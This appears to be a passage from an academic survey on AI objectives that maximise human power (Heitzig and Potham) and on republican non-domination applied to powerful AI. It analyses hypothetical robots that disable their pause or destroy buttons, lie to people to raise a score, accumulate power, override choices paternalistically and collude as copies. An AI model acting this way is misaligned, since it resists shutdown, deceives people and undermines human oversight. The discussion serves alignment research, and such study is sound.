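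The robot needs a list of goals each person might have, a model of how the world works, and a model of how each person would behave while pursuing each goal. It never tries to find out what anyone currently wants.

### From one goal to one person's power

A goal here is a set of states, such as every state in which a certain parcel is in York. A person's *goal-attainment capability* for a goal g, written C(s, g), is 1 in any state that satisfies the goal and 0 if the process ends without satisfying it. In every other state,

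C(s, g) = γₕ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′

where γₕ is the person's discount rate. The average assumes that she pursues g, that the robot follows its own policy, and that other people pursue goals drawn at random. C is therefore the discounted probability that she attains g if she pursues it. If a robot carries out a manager's orders correctly nine times out of ten and delivery takes two steps, her capability is 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73 with γₕ = 0.9. POWER assumes the best policy for each goal, whereas C depends on what the person would probably do, so a confusing control panel reduces it.

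The *recursion* axiom restricts the formula most. It makes capability in one state depend only on the probability of each capability level in the next state. Together with an independence condition from expected-utility theory, it limits the formula to a function of an average. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest such function and describe this as a pragmatic choice.

*Individual power* combines a person's capabilities for all her possible goals:

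I(s) = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of C(s, g)^ζ

The parameter ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. The table ignores delay.

| Goals the manager could attain | Power with ζ = 1 | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four, for certain | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Either of two, for certain | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Any of four, with probability 0.9 | 1.85 bits | 1.70 bits |
| Any of four, with probability 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
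| Any of four, with probability 1/4 | 0 bits | −2 bits |

With ζ = 1, four goals at even odds give as much power as two certain ones. The axiom of *reliability preference* rules this out by requiring that power increase when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so ζ must be greater than 1. The axiom of *delay invariance* requires that multiplying all capabilities by the same factor never change which situation gives more power, so each capability C must enter the sum raised to a fixed exponent. The logarithm makes power additive across unrelated parts of a person's life.

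Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. With four possible outcomes, someone who fully controls the outcome has 2 bits, someone facing one fixed outcome has 0, and someone whose outcome depends on chance alone has −2. This symmetry is little evidence of how much people value reliability.

Negative power also conflicts with their axiom of *coverage*, under which every state satisfies at least one goal. With coverage, the present state always adds 1 to the sum, so the last row of the table becomes log₂(1 + 4/16) = 0.32 bits. Their proofs require coverage, but several of their examples omit it, as do the examples below. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues exclude goals that a person has attained at the start, so their theorem linking empowerment to goals doesn't directly apply to the version with coverage.

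The measure can exceed empowerment or fall below it. Suppose a person makes one choice, never errs, and has every outcome as a separate goal. Heitzig and Potham prove that her individual power with ζ = 1 is then at least as high as her empowerment. For two commands that each fail one time in ten, her power is 0.85 bits and her empowerment is 0.53 bits. With ζ = 2 her power is 0.70 bits, and they compare it with a version of empowerment that subtracts the remaining uncertainty about the outcome, which is only 0.06 bits. Her power can fall below her empowerment when she makes mistakes, because empowerment ignores them. If the commands work perfectly but she gives the wrong one three times in ten, her empowerment is one bit while her power with ζ = 2 is slightly below zero.

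### From one person to everyone

*Present aggregate power* combines the individual figures:

P(s) = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI)

where ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. Someone with very little power adds a large term to the sum, and someone with a great deal adds almost nothing. The table uses ξ = 1. In each row the two people have 4 bits between them.

| First person | Second person | Sum | Aggregate power |
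|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 1/8 + 1/2 | 0.68 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | 1/16 + 1 | −0.09 |

The decisive axiom is *inequality aversion*, under which moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increases P, as long as their ranking doesn't reverse. An alternative axiom, *limited trade-off*, leads to the same formula. Under this axiom, one person's loss of power can be so large that no gain to another, equally powerful person makes up for it.

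### The future and the choice of action

A robot that cared only about present power might exhaust everything people will need next year. *Long-term power* therefore covers all future steps t:

L(s) = −log₂ of the expected value of (the sum over t of γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ

Here γᵣ is the robot's discount rate, η (eta) sets its aversion to uneven power over time, and ρ (rho) sets its aversion to uncertainty. Delay invariance again rules out the most options, leaving three kinds of formula for combining power over time: those that add it up, those that favour peaks and those that favour evenness. From the options the axioms allow, Heitzig and Potham choose a formula that favours evenness and, for similar reasons, one that penalises uncertainty.

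With η = ρ = 1, a plan that guarantees an aggregate power of 1 at the final step is better than one that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The second plan has a higher average, 1.5, but its long-term power is −log₂(0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.83, compared with 1 for the first.

The robot then chooses an action by *soft maximisation*. Each action's probability is proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term power the action leads to, after the same penalty for uncertainty, and βᵣ sets how strongly the robot favours the best action. If one action gives two people 2 bits each and another gives them 3 and 1, a robot with βᵣ = 5 picks the equal outcome about 75 per cent of the time. A delay that affects all actions equally lowers every Q by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change.

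Lummis (2025), announcing a talk by Heitzig in *GSAI Seminar October 2025*, writes that a full maximiser would be "guaranteed" not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and this definition of power. Soft maximisation is meant to allow for errors in both.

Soft maximisation is a limited safeguard, because choosing randomly does not make the robot cautious. If the model wrongly rates a harmful action as the best one, the robot still takes it more often than any other. It also gives every available action some chance of being chosen. With βᵣ = 1, an action 20 bits worse than the best is about a millionth as probable, but a robot that makes one decision a second makes about a million in twelve days. In their 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot use a low βᵣ when it predicts its own future behaviour, so that it plans for its mistakes, and a higher one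 when it acts.

### Menus, confirmation and commitments

An empowerment maximiser would offer a person as many options as possible. The new objective weighs the goals that extra options add against the mistakes they make more likely. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person offered k options gets the one she wants with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β describes how reliably she chooses. The best number of options is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

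With β = 3, she would pick the wrong one of two options about one time in 20. With ζ = 2, the robot would offer her 19 options, and she would get the one she wanted only 53 per cent of the time. Someone who errs once in a thousand between two options would be offered about a thousand, and would also get the one they wanted about half the time. So the objective limits menus, but they would still be longer than most people would find comfortable. The model also leaves out the effort of reading them. A higher ζ shortens the menu, and with ζ = 10 the first person would be offered two options.

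Suppose a robot can do either of two tasks, and a person gives or confirms an order wrongly one time in ten. If the confirmation doesn't match the order, they start again. With a discount factor of γₕ = 0.99, the person's capability for the task she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham had it ask twice because their calculation left out the delay in the final, successful round.

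This result assumes that the robot cares only about the person's present power. If it also valued her later power, it would ask more often, since she keeps both options until it acts. Heitzig and Potham argue that it would still obey eventually, because a choice the robot never carries out gives her no power.

The robot can increase people's power by telling them what it will do. In an example from the 2025 supplement, a person can press either of two buttons, and the robot can then do task A or task B. If the robot hasn't said what the buttons do, she presses one at random and gets the task she wants half the time, so her power with ζ = 2 is −1 bit. If the robot does task A without waiting, her power is 0 bits. If the robot commits to a meaning for each button and she presses the correct one nine times out of ten, her power is 0.70 bits.

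Heitzig and Potham prove a general version for one perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out. If the robot can make binding promises and she doesn't care about the promises themselves, it does at least as well by committing to what it would have done anyway. A full policy is usually too long to explain, so a robot with a few buttons would have to group her possible goals and give each button the policy that best serves one group. This lets a robot that knows nothing about her goals still follow her instructions. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow social norms, such as driving on the usual side of the road, because people's plans depend on them, but they don't formally prove this.

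### Pausing the robot and destroying it

Heitzig and Potham's analysis supports only a conditional form of corrigibility, although they describe corrigibility as emerging from the objective. Suppose the robot decides whether its pause button and its destroy button work. Each working button gives a person one more choice, worth 1 bit. But she loses the robot's help while it is paused, and forever if someone destroys it.

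The table gives the highest per-step chance of being paused at which the robot would keep the pause button working, with γᵣ = 0.99 and ξ = η = 1.

| What the robot's help is worth | Highest acceptable chance of a pause |
|---|---|
| 1 bit (twice as many attainable goals) | any |
| 3 bits (eight times as many) | 14% |
| 10 bits (about a thousand times as many) | 0.1% |

(These figures correct a slip in the 2026 proof, which states power in bits but then treats the figures as numbers of goals. Its own example, with powers of 100 and 90, gives a limit of about 1/11. The conclusion that the robot usually permits pausing survives only if its help is worth a few bits or people rarely pause it.)

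The robot has much less reason to keep the destroy button working, because the loss is permanent. If the robot's help is worth 3 bits and the chance of a pause is 1 per cent, it keeps the destroy button working only if the chance of destruction is below about 1 in 2,800 per step.

A robot with this objective therefore tolerates less interruption the more useful it believes it is. The model also treats a press of either button as a random event that deprives people of the robot's help. In practice, people usually switch a machine off because it is doing something wrong, but the model includes no case in which the robot is harmful. A robot with a mistaken world model could disable both buttons when people most needed them.

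As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose that the robot assume it has some chance, at every step, of becoming corrupted and working to reduce people's power from then on. This would give it a reason to leave people a way to destroy it, but Heitzig and Potham don't work out how strong that reason would be. It seems safer to require both buttons to work regardless of the result of the power calculation.

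### Algorithms and the gridworld test

In a small world that always ends, a computer can calculate everything exactly by starting from the final states and working backwards. For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham proposed a two-phase learning method in 2025. The first phase learns how each person would act for each possible goal, assuming that the person expects the robot to do the worst its commitments allow. This assumption is meant to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not to be realistic.

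The second phase keeps this model of people fixed. The robot tries out actions, estimates how often people would attain each goal, converts these estimates into power and learns which actions increase it. The researchers expect the first phase to settle reliably but are less sure about the second, because the robot's policy changes people's power and their power changes its policy. Even the equations for human behaviour can have several solutions. In a small example with a single goal, the researchers found up to three, depending on how reliably the person acts. In the most pessimistic solution, the person sees little advantage in the better action and takes it only slightly more than half the time, which keeps the action's value low and confirms her expectation.

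The test of the method used one grid with one robot and one simulated person, who stood behind a locked door. Every open cell counted as a possible goal, and the robot was not told which one the person wanted. The parameters were ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1 and βᵣ = 5. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

The result shows that the objective can produce a useful sequence of actions without a reward for any single step, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the theory. The grid contained only one person, so the test could not show how the robot would share power between people. The test also included no pause button, commitments or dangerous options, and it did not compare the robot with one that maximised empowerment, which might well have opened the door too. The 2026 paper adds proofs but no experiments, and leaves tests of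 larger systems to later work.

### Deception and other side effects

The objective can reward deception. In an example from the 2025 supplement, two people each decide whether to cooperate in pursuing their goals. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one does, the cooperator succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other person succeeds for certain. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. When both have correct beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. But if the robot convinces each that the other will not cooperate, both cooperate, because each expects to succeed with probability 1/3 by cooperating and only 1/6 otherwise.

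With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the lie raises aggregate power from −3.32 to −1.83. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and what its own model predicts, which would give it a reason to share its predictions. But the penalty would have to exceed the benefit of each lie, which is about 1.5 bits in this example. If the robot could help the two people make a binding agreement, they would achieve the same result without the lie.

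The robot can also gain power for itself as a by-product. Suppose it opens a series of boxes, each containing ten switches that control different parts of the world. People can read the labels on four switches in each box, and only the robot can read the other six. It hands over the four and moves on to the next box, because explaining or delivering the rest would delay the next increase in people's power. After five boxes, people have 20 switches and the robot has 30. Research could follow the same pattern if the robot alone understood most of its findings.

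Heitzig and Potham question whether the robot's growing power is a problem when people's power is growing too. It is harmless only if the robot keeps its objective and has an accurate model, since the formula includes no penalty for the robot's own power. The 2025 supplement also considers switches that could destroy the world. A soft maximiser would eventually stop deliberately opening boxes because it might flip such a switch by mistake, but it could still open another box by mistake.

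A related danger is that people may come to depend on the robot and lose the skills they would need if it failed. The formula counts this loss only if the robot expects to fail. The proposed remedy is to make the robot assume that it has some chance of breaking down at every step, which would give it more reason to teach people to manage without it.

Finally, concern for people's future power can make the robot paternalistic. In another example, the robot can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. The robot hands over the pill only if the chance of her taking it is below about one in a million per step, assuming a discount rate of 0.99 and that she could otherwise attain about 100 goals. Most people would approve of the robot withholding the pill, but the same reasoning would apply to any permanent choice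 that greatly narrows someone's future, including choices she has good reasons to make.

### How much protection the least powerful get

Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights. Suppose three people can each choose between two goals, so each has 1 bit. With ξ = 1, taking away one person's choice raises the sum in the formula for P by 1/2. Increasing another person's power, by however much, lowers the sum by less than 1/2, so no gain to one other person can make up for the loss.

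Gains to both of the others can outweigh one person's loss of their last bit of power. If each goes from two attainable goals to eight, their gains lower the sum by 3/4. In general, the loss of a person's last bit outweighs any gain to k others who start with 1 bit each, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person in this way against gains to eight billion others would require ξ to be about 33.

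Many small gains to people who already have a lot of power can also outweigh one person's loss of their last bit. When ξ = 1, this happens if 1,025 people with 10 bits each gain one more. When ξ = 2, it takes just over a million such people. A higher ξ has the opposite drawback, because a small gain to the worst-off person can outweigh large losses to many others. When ξ = 10, raising that person from 1 bit to 1.1 would justify taking a whole bit from each of 512 people who have 3.

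*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) proves that this dilemma doesn't depend on one formula. Suppose someone denies that tiny gains to enough well-off people can ever justify a much larger loss to the worst-off, and accepts that duplicating the whole population should not change which outcome is better, a condition that P satisfies. She must then give the worst-off full priority, even when a tiny gain to them imposes large losses on any number of others. In *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics*, Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) report a questionnaire study in which most participants rejected both extremes.

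No value of ξ therefore matches what most people seem to want. A designer could keep ξ moderate and add a separate rule that the robot must never take away anyone's last choice. This rule would break the axiom that P changes smoothly with each person's power, but it would express a right more directly than a very high ξ does.

The formula doesn't always lead to equality. In the 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham show that a robot would split resources equally if each extra unit added no more power than the one before. If power rose with the square of a person's resources, the robot would give a single unit to one of two people, but it would split two units equally.

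### Ignoring what people actually want

Suppose a manager sends all her parcels to York, and half of them arrive. The robot can either make delivery to York certain or make delivery certain to both Leeds and Hull, which she has never been able to reach. With ζ = 2, the first improvement adds 3/4 to the sum behind her individual power and the second adds 2, so the robot prefers the second, even if she has never had a parcel for either city.

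Heitzig and Potham accept such results because people's goals change and are hard to infer. A robot that ignores those goals also doesn't need personal data about each individual. They describe a compromise in which the robot gives more weight to goals that a person's behaviour suggests she has, and gradually forgets what it has learned. It would behave more like an ordinary assistant or more like a robot that only protects options, depending on how fast it learns and forgets.

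Another option is to use the measure as a limit. The robot would help its principal in the usual way, but could take an action only if long-term power would be at least as high as if present aggregate power lasted forever. This use seems more promising, because the manager would get her deliveries to York and the robot would not have to maximise an imperfect measure. But after a disaster, every available action might break the limit. And because the limit applies to the total, large gains for some people could still offset another person's loss.

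Someone also has to list the possible goals, and near-duplicates such as the red and blue buses inflate the result. Heitzig and Potham suggest avoiding such a list by counting every possible continuation of events as a goal, but this brings back empowerment's problem with useless control. Ignoring delay, a person who can flip one of seven useless switches, or none, at each of three steps has 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 such goals. Her power would be 9.2 bits even if she could attain nothing she might care about.

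### Who counts, and what groups can do

The formula for P assumes a fixed list of people, and P depends heavily on who is on it. By one of the axioms, adding a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, so adding anyone with less power lowers it. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate power of 1, while three such people have 0.42. If one of the three dies and the robot removes her from the list, P rises back to 1. If she stays on the list with 0 bits, P falls to −0.58.

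A robot must therefore never be able to improve its score by shortening the list. Keeping dead people on the list prevents this, but the question of future people remains, because every birth would lower P. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that large-scale uses will raise questions about population and about who counts as human, but they do not answer them.

They also did not study people's power over one another, or develop a measure of what people can do together. This matters for voting. Suppose 1,001 people choose between two policies by majority vote, and each expects the others to vote at random. A voter gets the policy she votes for with probability 0.513, so with ζ = 2 her power over the result is log₂(2 × 0.513²) = −0.93 bits. If the robot cancels the vote and imposes one of the policies, one goal is certain and the other impossible, so her power is 0 bits. Everyone's measured power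 rises, including that of people who wanted the other policy. Adding a goal for the present state wouldn't reverse the comparison, because it adds 1 to the sum in both cases.

The preference for reliability causes this result, since a guaranteed outcome raises the score even when nobody affected had any say in it. A vote scores higher than imposing a policy when there are three voters, because each person has enough influence, but imposing a policy scores higher when there are five or more.

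Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could also measure what groups can attain together. The 1,001 voters could secure either policy by agreeing on it, so as a group they have 1 bit of power, which they would lose if the robot cancelled the vote. A robot using such a measure would have a reason to protect elections, but someone would first have to decide which of the 2^1001 possible groups of voters should count.

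## The requirement that power be answerable to those under it

Heitzig and Potham's robot would give people as much power as it could, but if its objective changed, it could take that power back. *Republican* political philosophers consider this dependence itself a loss of freedom, however well the robot behaves. They are named after the Roman republic, whose writers contrasted free citizens with slaves. A slave with a kind master could do a great deal, but only because the master allowed it.

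*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) is a recent statement of the view. An agent interferes with someone's choice if it removes an option, replaces it (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do one of these things. It *dominates* that person if it can interfere more or less at will. An employer who can sack staff for their political opinions dominates them even if he lets them speak freely at election time, because they speak with his permission.

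The argument applies directly to a very powerful AI system. People are free only if nobody can interfere with them at will. A system that could overrule everyone has that ability even if it never uses it, so its good conduct is not enough to make them free. Someone else must be able to control how it uses its power.

### A benevolent agent that could overrule everyone

A hypothetical robot sends a manager's parcels to York or Leeds, as she orders. The control system also lets the robot change any order, and nobody can reverse the change. The robot is benevolent and has never changed an order.

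Measures of what people can attain are barely affected by this ability. If the robot has a 1 per cent chance of insisting on York and a 1 per cent chance of insisting on Leeds, the manager gets the city she wants 99 per cent of the time. On Heitzig and Potham's measure with ζ = 2, she has 0.97 bits of power out of a possible 1. Pettit would say that she still depends on the robot's will for every parcel. Her reason to worry about interference grows with its probability, but she has a separate reason to object to being in the robot's power, however unlikely interference is.

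Pettit objects most to such power when it extends to *basic liberties*, the choices that matter most for living well in a particular society, such as where to live, what to say and whom to associate with. In his view, people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Choosing a parcel's destination is probably not a basic liberty, so the manager would have a much stronger complaint if the same robot could decide where she lived.

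Training a robot never to overrule anyone may not be enough to protect the people under it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains that Pettit does not accept a moral commitment as protection, because an agent can abandon it. An internal limit counts only if it makes the agent unable to act, as a phobia might. By this standard, the manager would be free if developers deleted the robot's command to change orders, but not if they only trained the robot to dislike using it. Training might count if it made the robot unable even to consider the command.

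Pettit also holds that an agent dominates only if it knows about its power. A robot that had not discovered the command would therefore not yet dominate the manager. Operators would still want to delete the command before the robot found it.

### Freedom across possible situations

List (2005), in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law*, gives the idea a formal version. He treats each combination of people's preferences as a possible world. A person is free to choose between two options in a given world if society's choice follows her preference there. For republican freedom, the same must be true in all relevant possible worlds:

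for every possible combination of preferences, if she prefers x to y, society chooses x, and if she prefers y to x, society chooses y.

The table applies this to the manager, with the robot's wishes included among the preferences.

| | Robot has no wish of its own | Robot wants York | Robot wants Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager wants York | York | York | Leeds |
| Manager wants Leeds | Leeds | York | Leeds |

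List calls the options open to someone in one particular world her *capability set*, and the options open to her in every relevant world her *rights set*. While the robot has no preference of its own, the manager's capability set contains both Leeds and York. Her rights set is empty, because she cannot have parcels sent to Leeds if the robot prefers York, or to York if the robot prefers Leeds. Deleting the robot's command would put both cities in her rights set without changing where any parcel goes today.

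Ranking societies by their capability sets can give a different order from ranking them by their rights sets. List compares a rich country, whose absolute ruler generously gives people many choices, with a poor republic that guarantees a few choices by law. People in the rich country have larger capability sets but empty rights sets. Republicans prefer the poor republic, while someone who cared only about the absence of actual interference would have to prefer the rich country.

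Guaranteeing people's freedom can conflict with respecting their unanimous preferences, as List shows by adapting a theorem of the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose Ann or Ben could work an extra shift, or it could go unfilled. Each has a guaranteed right to choose between working the shift and leaving it unfilled. Ann thinks Ben is careless, so she would rather leave it unfilled than work it herself, but would rather work it herself than have Ben do it. Ben would most like Ann to work, then himself, then nobody. Ann's right rules out her working, since she prefers to leave the shift unfilled. Ben's right rules out leaving it unfilled, since he would rather work it himself. Both prefer Ann working to Ben working, so a rule that unanimous preferences must prevail rules out Ben, and no permissible outcome remains.

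The theorem shows that no system can always give two people such rights and also respect unanimous preferences, if people can have any preferences. The conflict disappears if people don't have such preferences about each other's affairs, but no institution can easily guarantee that. In this example it seems reasonable to give up unanimity and let Ben work, even though both would have preferred Ann to do it.

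### Which possibilities count

The formal definition depends on which worlds are relevant. *Freedom as independence* (List and Valentini, 2016) also requires constraints to be absent robustly, but it doesn't exempt constraints that are justified or under proper control. If the staff vote for a rule against blocking fire exits, Pettit can say that the rule doesn't dominate them, because they control it. For List and Valentini, the rule still reduces their freedom, though perhaps justifiably. They want to determine whether someone is free without first making a moral judgement about the constraint.

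*The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) describes the choices this approach leaves open. List and Valentini consider only "nearby" possible worlds, allow different kinds of possibility for different purposes, and allow robustness to be either a threshold or a matter of degree. These choices can change whether the robot makes the manager unfree. If company rules forbid the robot to change orders, the manager is free when only permitted actions count as possible, but unfree when everything the robot could physically do counts. A wider range of possible worlds might also include some in which an intruder takes over the control system.

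Carter and Shnayderman object that even a narrow range of possible worlds makes everyone unfree. Their example is Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps. She is very unlikely to do it, but a world in which she does can still be nearby, because only her decision would have to change. By List and Valentini's standard, Mark is then as unfree as a slave with a gentle master. Pettit's version partly avoids this result because Mark's wife could not stab him with impunity.

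They therefore prefer to weight each possible interference by its probability, given that the person tries to act. They apply this to the US Patriot Act, which gave the government broad investigative powers. On List and Valentini's view, the act reduced the freedom of an insurance worker in rural South Dakota as much as that of a Pakistani student of nuclear physics. Weighting by probability implies, more plausibly, that the student lost much more freedom.

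The disagreement affects which safeguard to choose. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot will want to change an order. Extra training would reduce this to 0.1 per cent, but nothing would stop the robot if it did want to. A lock would leave the chance at 10 per cent but block nine attempts out of ten. Weighting by probability favours the training, because the robot would change 0.1 per cent of orders with the training and 1 per cent with the lock. Lovett and Pettit's standard in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) favours the lock, because it requires protection to be as reliable as possible in each scenario, however unlikely, including those where the powerful agent is hostile.

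If the figures are reliable, it is hard to justify ten times as much interference for the sake of independence from the robot's will. The lock becomes more attractive if nobody can verify the 0.1 per cent figure, and verification is likely to be impossible when the robot's disposition was produced by training. Using both would reduce interference to 0.01 per cent. Neither safeguard gives complete protection, and republicans don't specify exactly how much protection is enough. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, considers their protection requirement too vague to settle whether republican freedom is possible.

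### Whether anyone can escape domination

Simpson argues that freedom from domination is impossible, because some group could always overpower any individual. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere with him alone, though any two could together. All three are kind, but the slave still has reason to keep them happy. Simpson concludes that together they dominate him, and that the same would be true of anyone who lives among other people.

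One way to resist this conclusion is to test each agent separately. Simpson discusses a test from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, which supposes that one agent wants to interfere, holds everyone else's will fixed, and checks whether interference follows. If all three masters are kind, none of them passes this test. Simpson replies that the test misses powers that people have only together. Holidaymakers on a beach may be able to rescue a swimmer by forming a chain, though none could do it alone. He therefore adds a test that changes the wills of a whole group at once, and the three masters pass it.

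Republicans can't simply deny that groups have such powers, because they need the state to protect people from each other and the people to be able to resist the state. Simpson presents this as a dilemma. If the people can act together against the government, they can also act together against any individual, but if they can't, the government dominates everyone.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has a power only if its members could use it as things stand. Suppose two strangers who live beside a jogger's route would each like to attack her, but could succeed only together. They can't act together unless each knows what the other wants and both know of a way to do it, and asking around would be risky. By contrast, the white customers of a café in the segregated American South might all know that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the rest would back him up. In that case, they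 dominate that customer even if none of them says anything.

The same distinction answers the dilemma. In a healthy democracy, citizens can expect others to support a protest against a government that abuses its power, but not an attack on a random neighbour. In Pettit's terms, it may be possible *that* a group will one day be able to attack you, but it is not yet possible *for* any group to do so.

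This reply works well for strangers but less well for small groups. Lovett and Pettit accept that three masters might find it very easy to reach an understanding, and that the slave could reasonably fear this, but say the masters don't dominate him until they can coordinate. This distinction seems to make little difference to the slave, and it would offer little comfort to people surrounded by many copies of one AI system, which could agree on a plan within seconds. Splitting a powerful system into smaller ones therefore protects people only if something also stops those systems from colluding.

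According to Pettit, Kolodny instead thinks the main wrong is *subordination*, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. Only individual human beings can stand in this relation, so an AI system could not subordinate anyone, though its owner could. Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, but considers it a less obvious wrong. His account therefore explains the wrong of a company ruling people through a machine better than the wrong of rule by a machine that nobody controls.

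### What power over people has to justify

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) distinguishes three dimensions of power over people. *Degree* is how large and reliable an agent's effects on someone are. *Scope* is how much of that person's life the agent can affect. *Concentration* is how many people the agent has power over. AI can increase all three. For example, a lender that automatically disables a car after one missed payment has a higher degree of power than one that has to send debt collectors, because the penalty is more certain.

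A tiny effect on each person can add up to a large effect on a population. Suppose a million people would each vote for either of two parties with probability 0.5, and an AI assistant raises the probability for one party to 0.502. The assistant changes the choices of about two voters in a thousand, so its power over any one voter is negligible. But that party's chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent.

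Lazar also thinks a computing system itself very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A system that only applies fixed rules is a tool of the people who set it up, but one that has learned its own behaviour and acts too quickly for its operators to control may have power itself. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already have such power. This is debatable, because their developers can retrain or withdraw them and so keep at least some control.

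By this test, an AI system that accepts every correction has little power of its own, but its principal has a great deal. Its corrigibility makes it answerable to the principal but doesn't make the principal answerable to anyone else.

Lazar thinks that power over others always needs justification, because it threatens individual freedom, social equality and people's ability to govern themselves together. He proposes three standards:

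- **What** the power is for. It must serve justified ends.
- **How** the agent uses it. Like cases should get like treatment, and people should be able to understand decisions and challenge them. Those in charge should face review and possible dismissal.
- **Who** uses it. They must have proper authority, and the more an institution shapes people's lives, the more important it is that its authority comes from them.

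A system can meet the *what* standard but fail the *who* standard. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps needed Google and Apple's cooperation to work well on most phones. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar argues that even if they struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries, an objection that good results might outweigh but would not remove.

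### A rule against incompatible plans

A designer might try to build respect for other people's choices into the system's own reasoning. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) proposes a formal principle of autonomy. It forbids an agent from adopting a plan it must rationally believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other agent has given informed consent.

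A plan here has the form "if C, do A", where C is the agent's reasons. Agent a's plan (if C₁, do A₁) is consistent with agent b's plan (if C₂, do A₂) when

◇ₐ P(A₁ and A₂) or not □ₐ P(C₁ and C₂)

P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that", and □ₐ means "rationality requires agent a to believe that". The plans are therefore consistent if the agent can rationally believe either that both actions could happen or that the two sets of reasons could never apply together.

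The second condition allows some uses of force. Suppose a man plans to cross the road if no cars are coming. He fails to notice a car, and a passer-by pulls him back. Their actions conflict, but she doesn't violate his autonomy, because his plan applies only if no car is coming and hers applies only if one is.

The rule would forbid the benevolent robot from having a plan such as "if York is better, send the parcel to York whatever the manager says". The manager might want Leeds on a day when the robot thinks York is better, and the parcel can't go to both. The plan breaks the rule even if that day never comes, so a robot with a perfect record can still be in violation. If the manager agreed in advance that the robot could divert parcels during floods, her own plan would include that exception, so there would be no conflict.

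But the rule applies only to plans an agent already has. A robot that has no plan to overrule anyone, but could adopt one tomorrow, obeys the rule and still dominates the manager. The rule also protects only ethical plans, so the robot has to judge which plans are ethical. If nobody can challenge its judgement, people again depend on its will.

The rule also largely ignores probability. Kim and colleagues consider a driver who will certainly kill or badly injure a pedestrian unless she brakes, but who may cause a crash with the car behind if she does. The rule permits only braking, because she can rationally believe that the crash might not happen. By the same reasoning, she would have to brake even if a crash were very likely and the vehicle behind were a full bus.

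### Holding a far more capable agent to account

Answerability requires people who can judge what an agent has done. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He considers a superintelligent system with authority over a limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties. People could override or dissolve the system, and its authority would lapse unless they regularly renewed it. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

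Rost assesses this arrangement on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, correction, non-domination, limited scope and resilience. He finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might fix the problems with scope and resilience, for instance through independent courts that enforce the limits or several systems that check each other. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new theory, because it is unclear what it would mean for people to contest the decisions of a system that outperforms them at everything relevant. He treats accountability and correction as depending mainly on technical progress.

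His most useful point is that safeguards can fail together if they share a weakness. A central bank publishes its minutes, its officials answer questions from legislators, and politicians can replace them. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. If each check missed one abuse in five, independently of the others, fewer than one in a hundred would get past all three. But if every check relied on overseers understanding decisions they could not follow, all three might miss the same abuses, in which case one in five would go unnoticed.

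Rost distinguishes reasoning that people haven't been able to see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict reoffending, is an example of the first kind, because its developer kept the method secret even though it was fairly simple. Better research tools might reveal the reasoning of an advanced AI system, but that would not help if no human could follow it.

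People could instead judge the system by its results, as they often judge doctors. Rost replies that a system with great influence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. The system might also shape the statistics people use to judge it.

One could object that Rost's test is rigged, because it comes from theories that require citizens to understand and contest their government. He answers that existing institutions get varied results on it, and that central banks largely meet its standard for accountability. This shows that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual safeguards to work. Those safeguards therefore fail almost by definition when the gap is radical. It is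 still an open question which real systems, in which kinds of work, would create such a gap.

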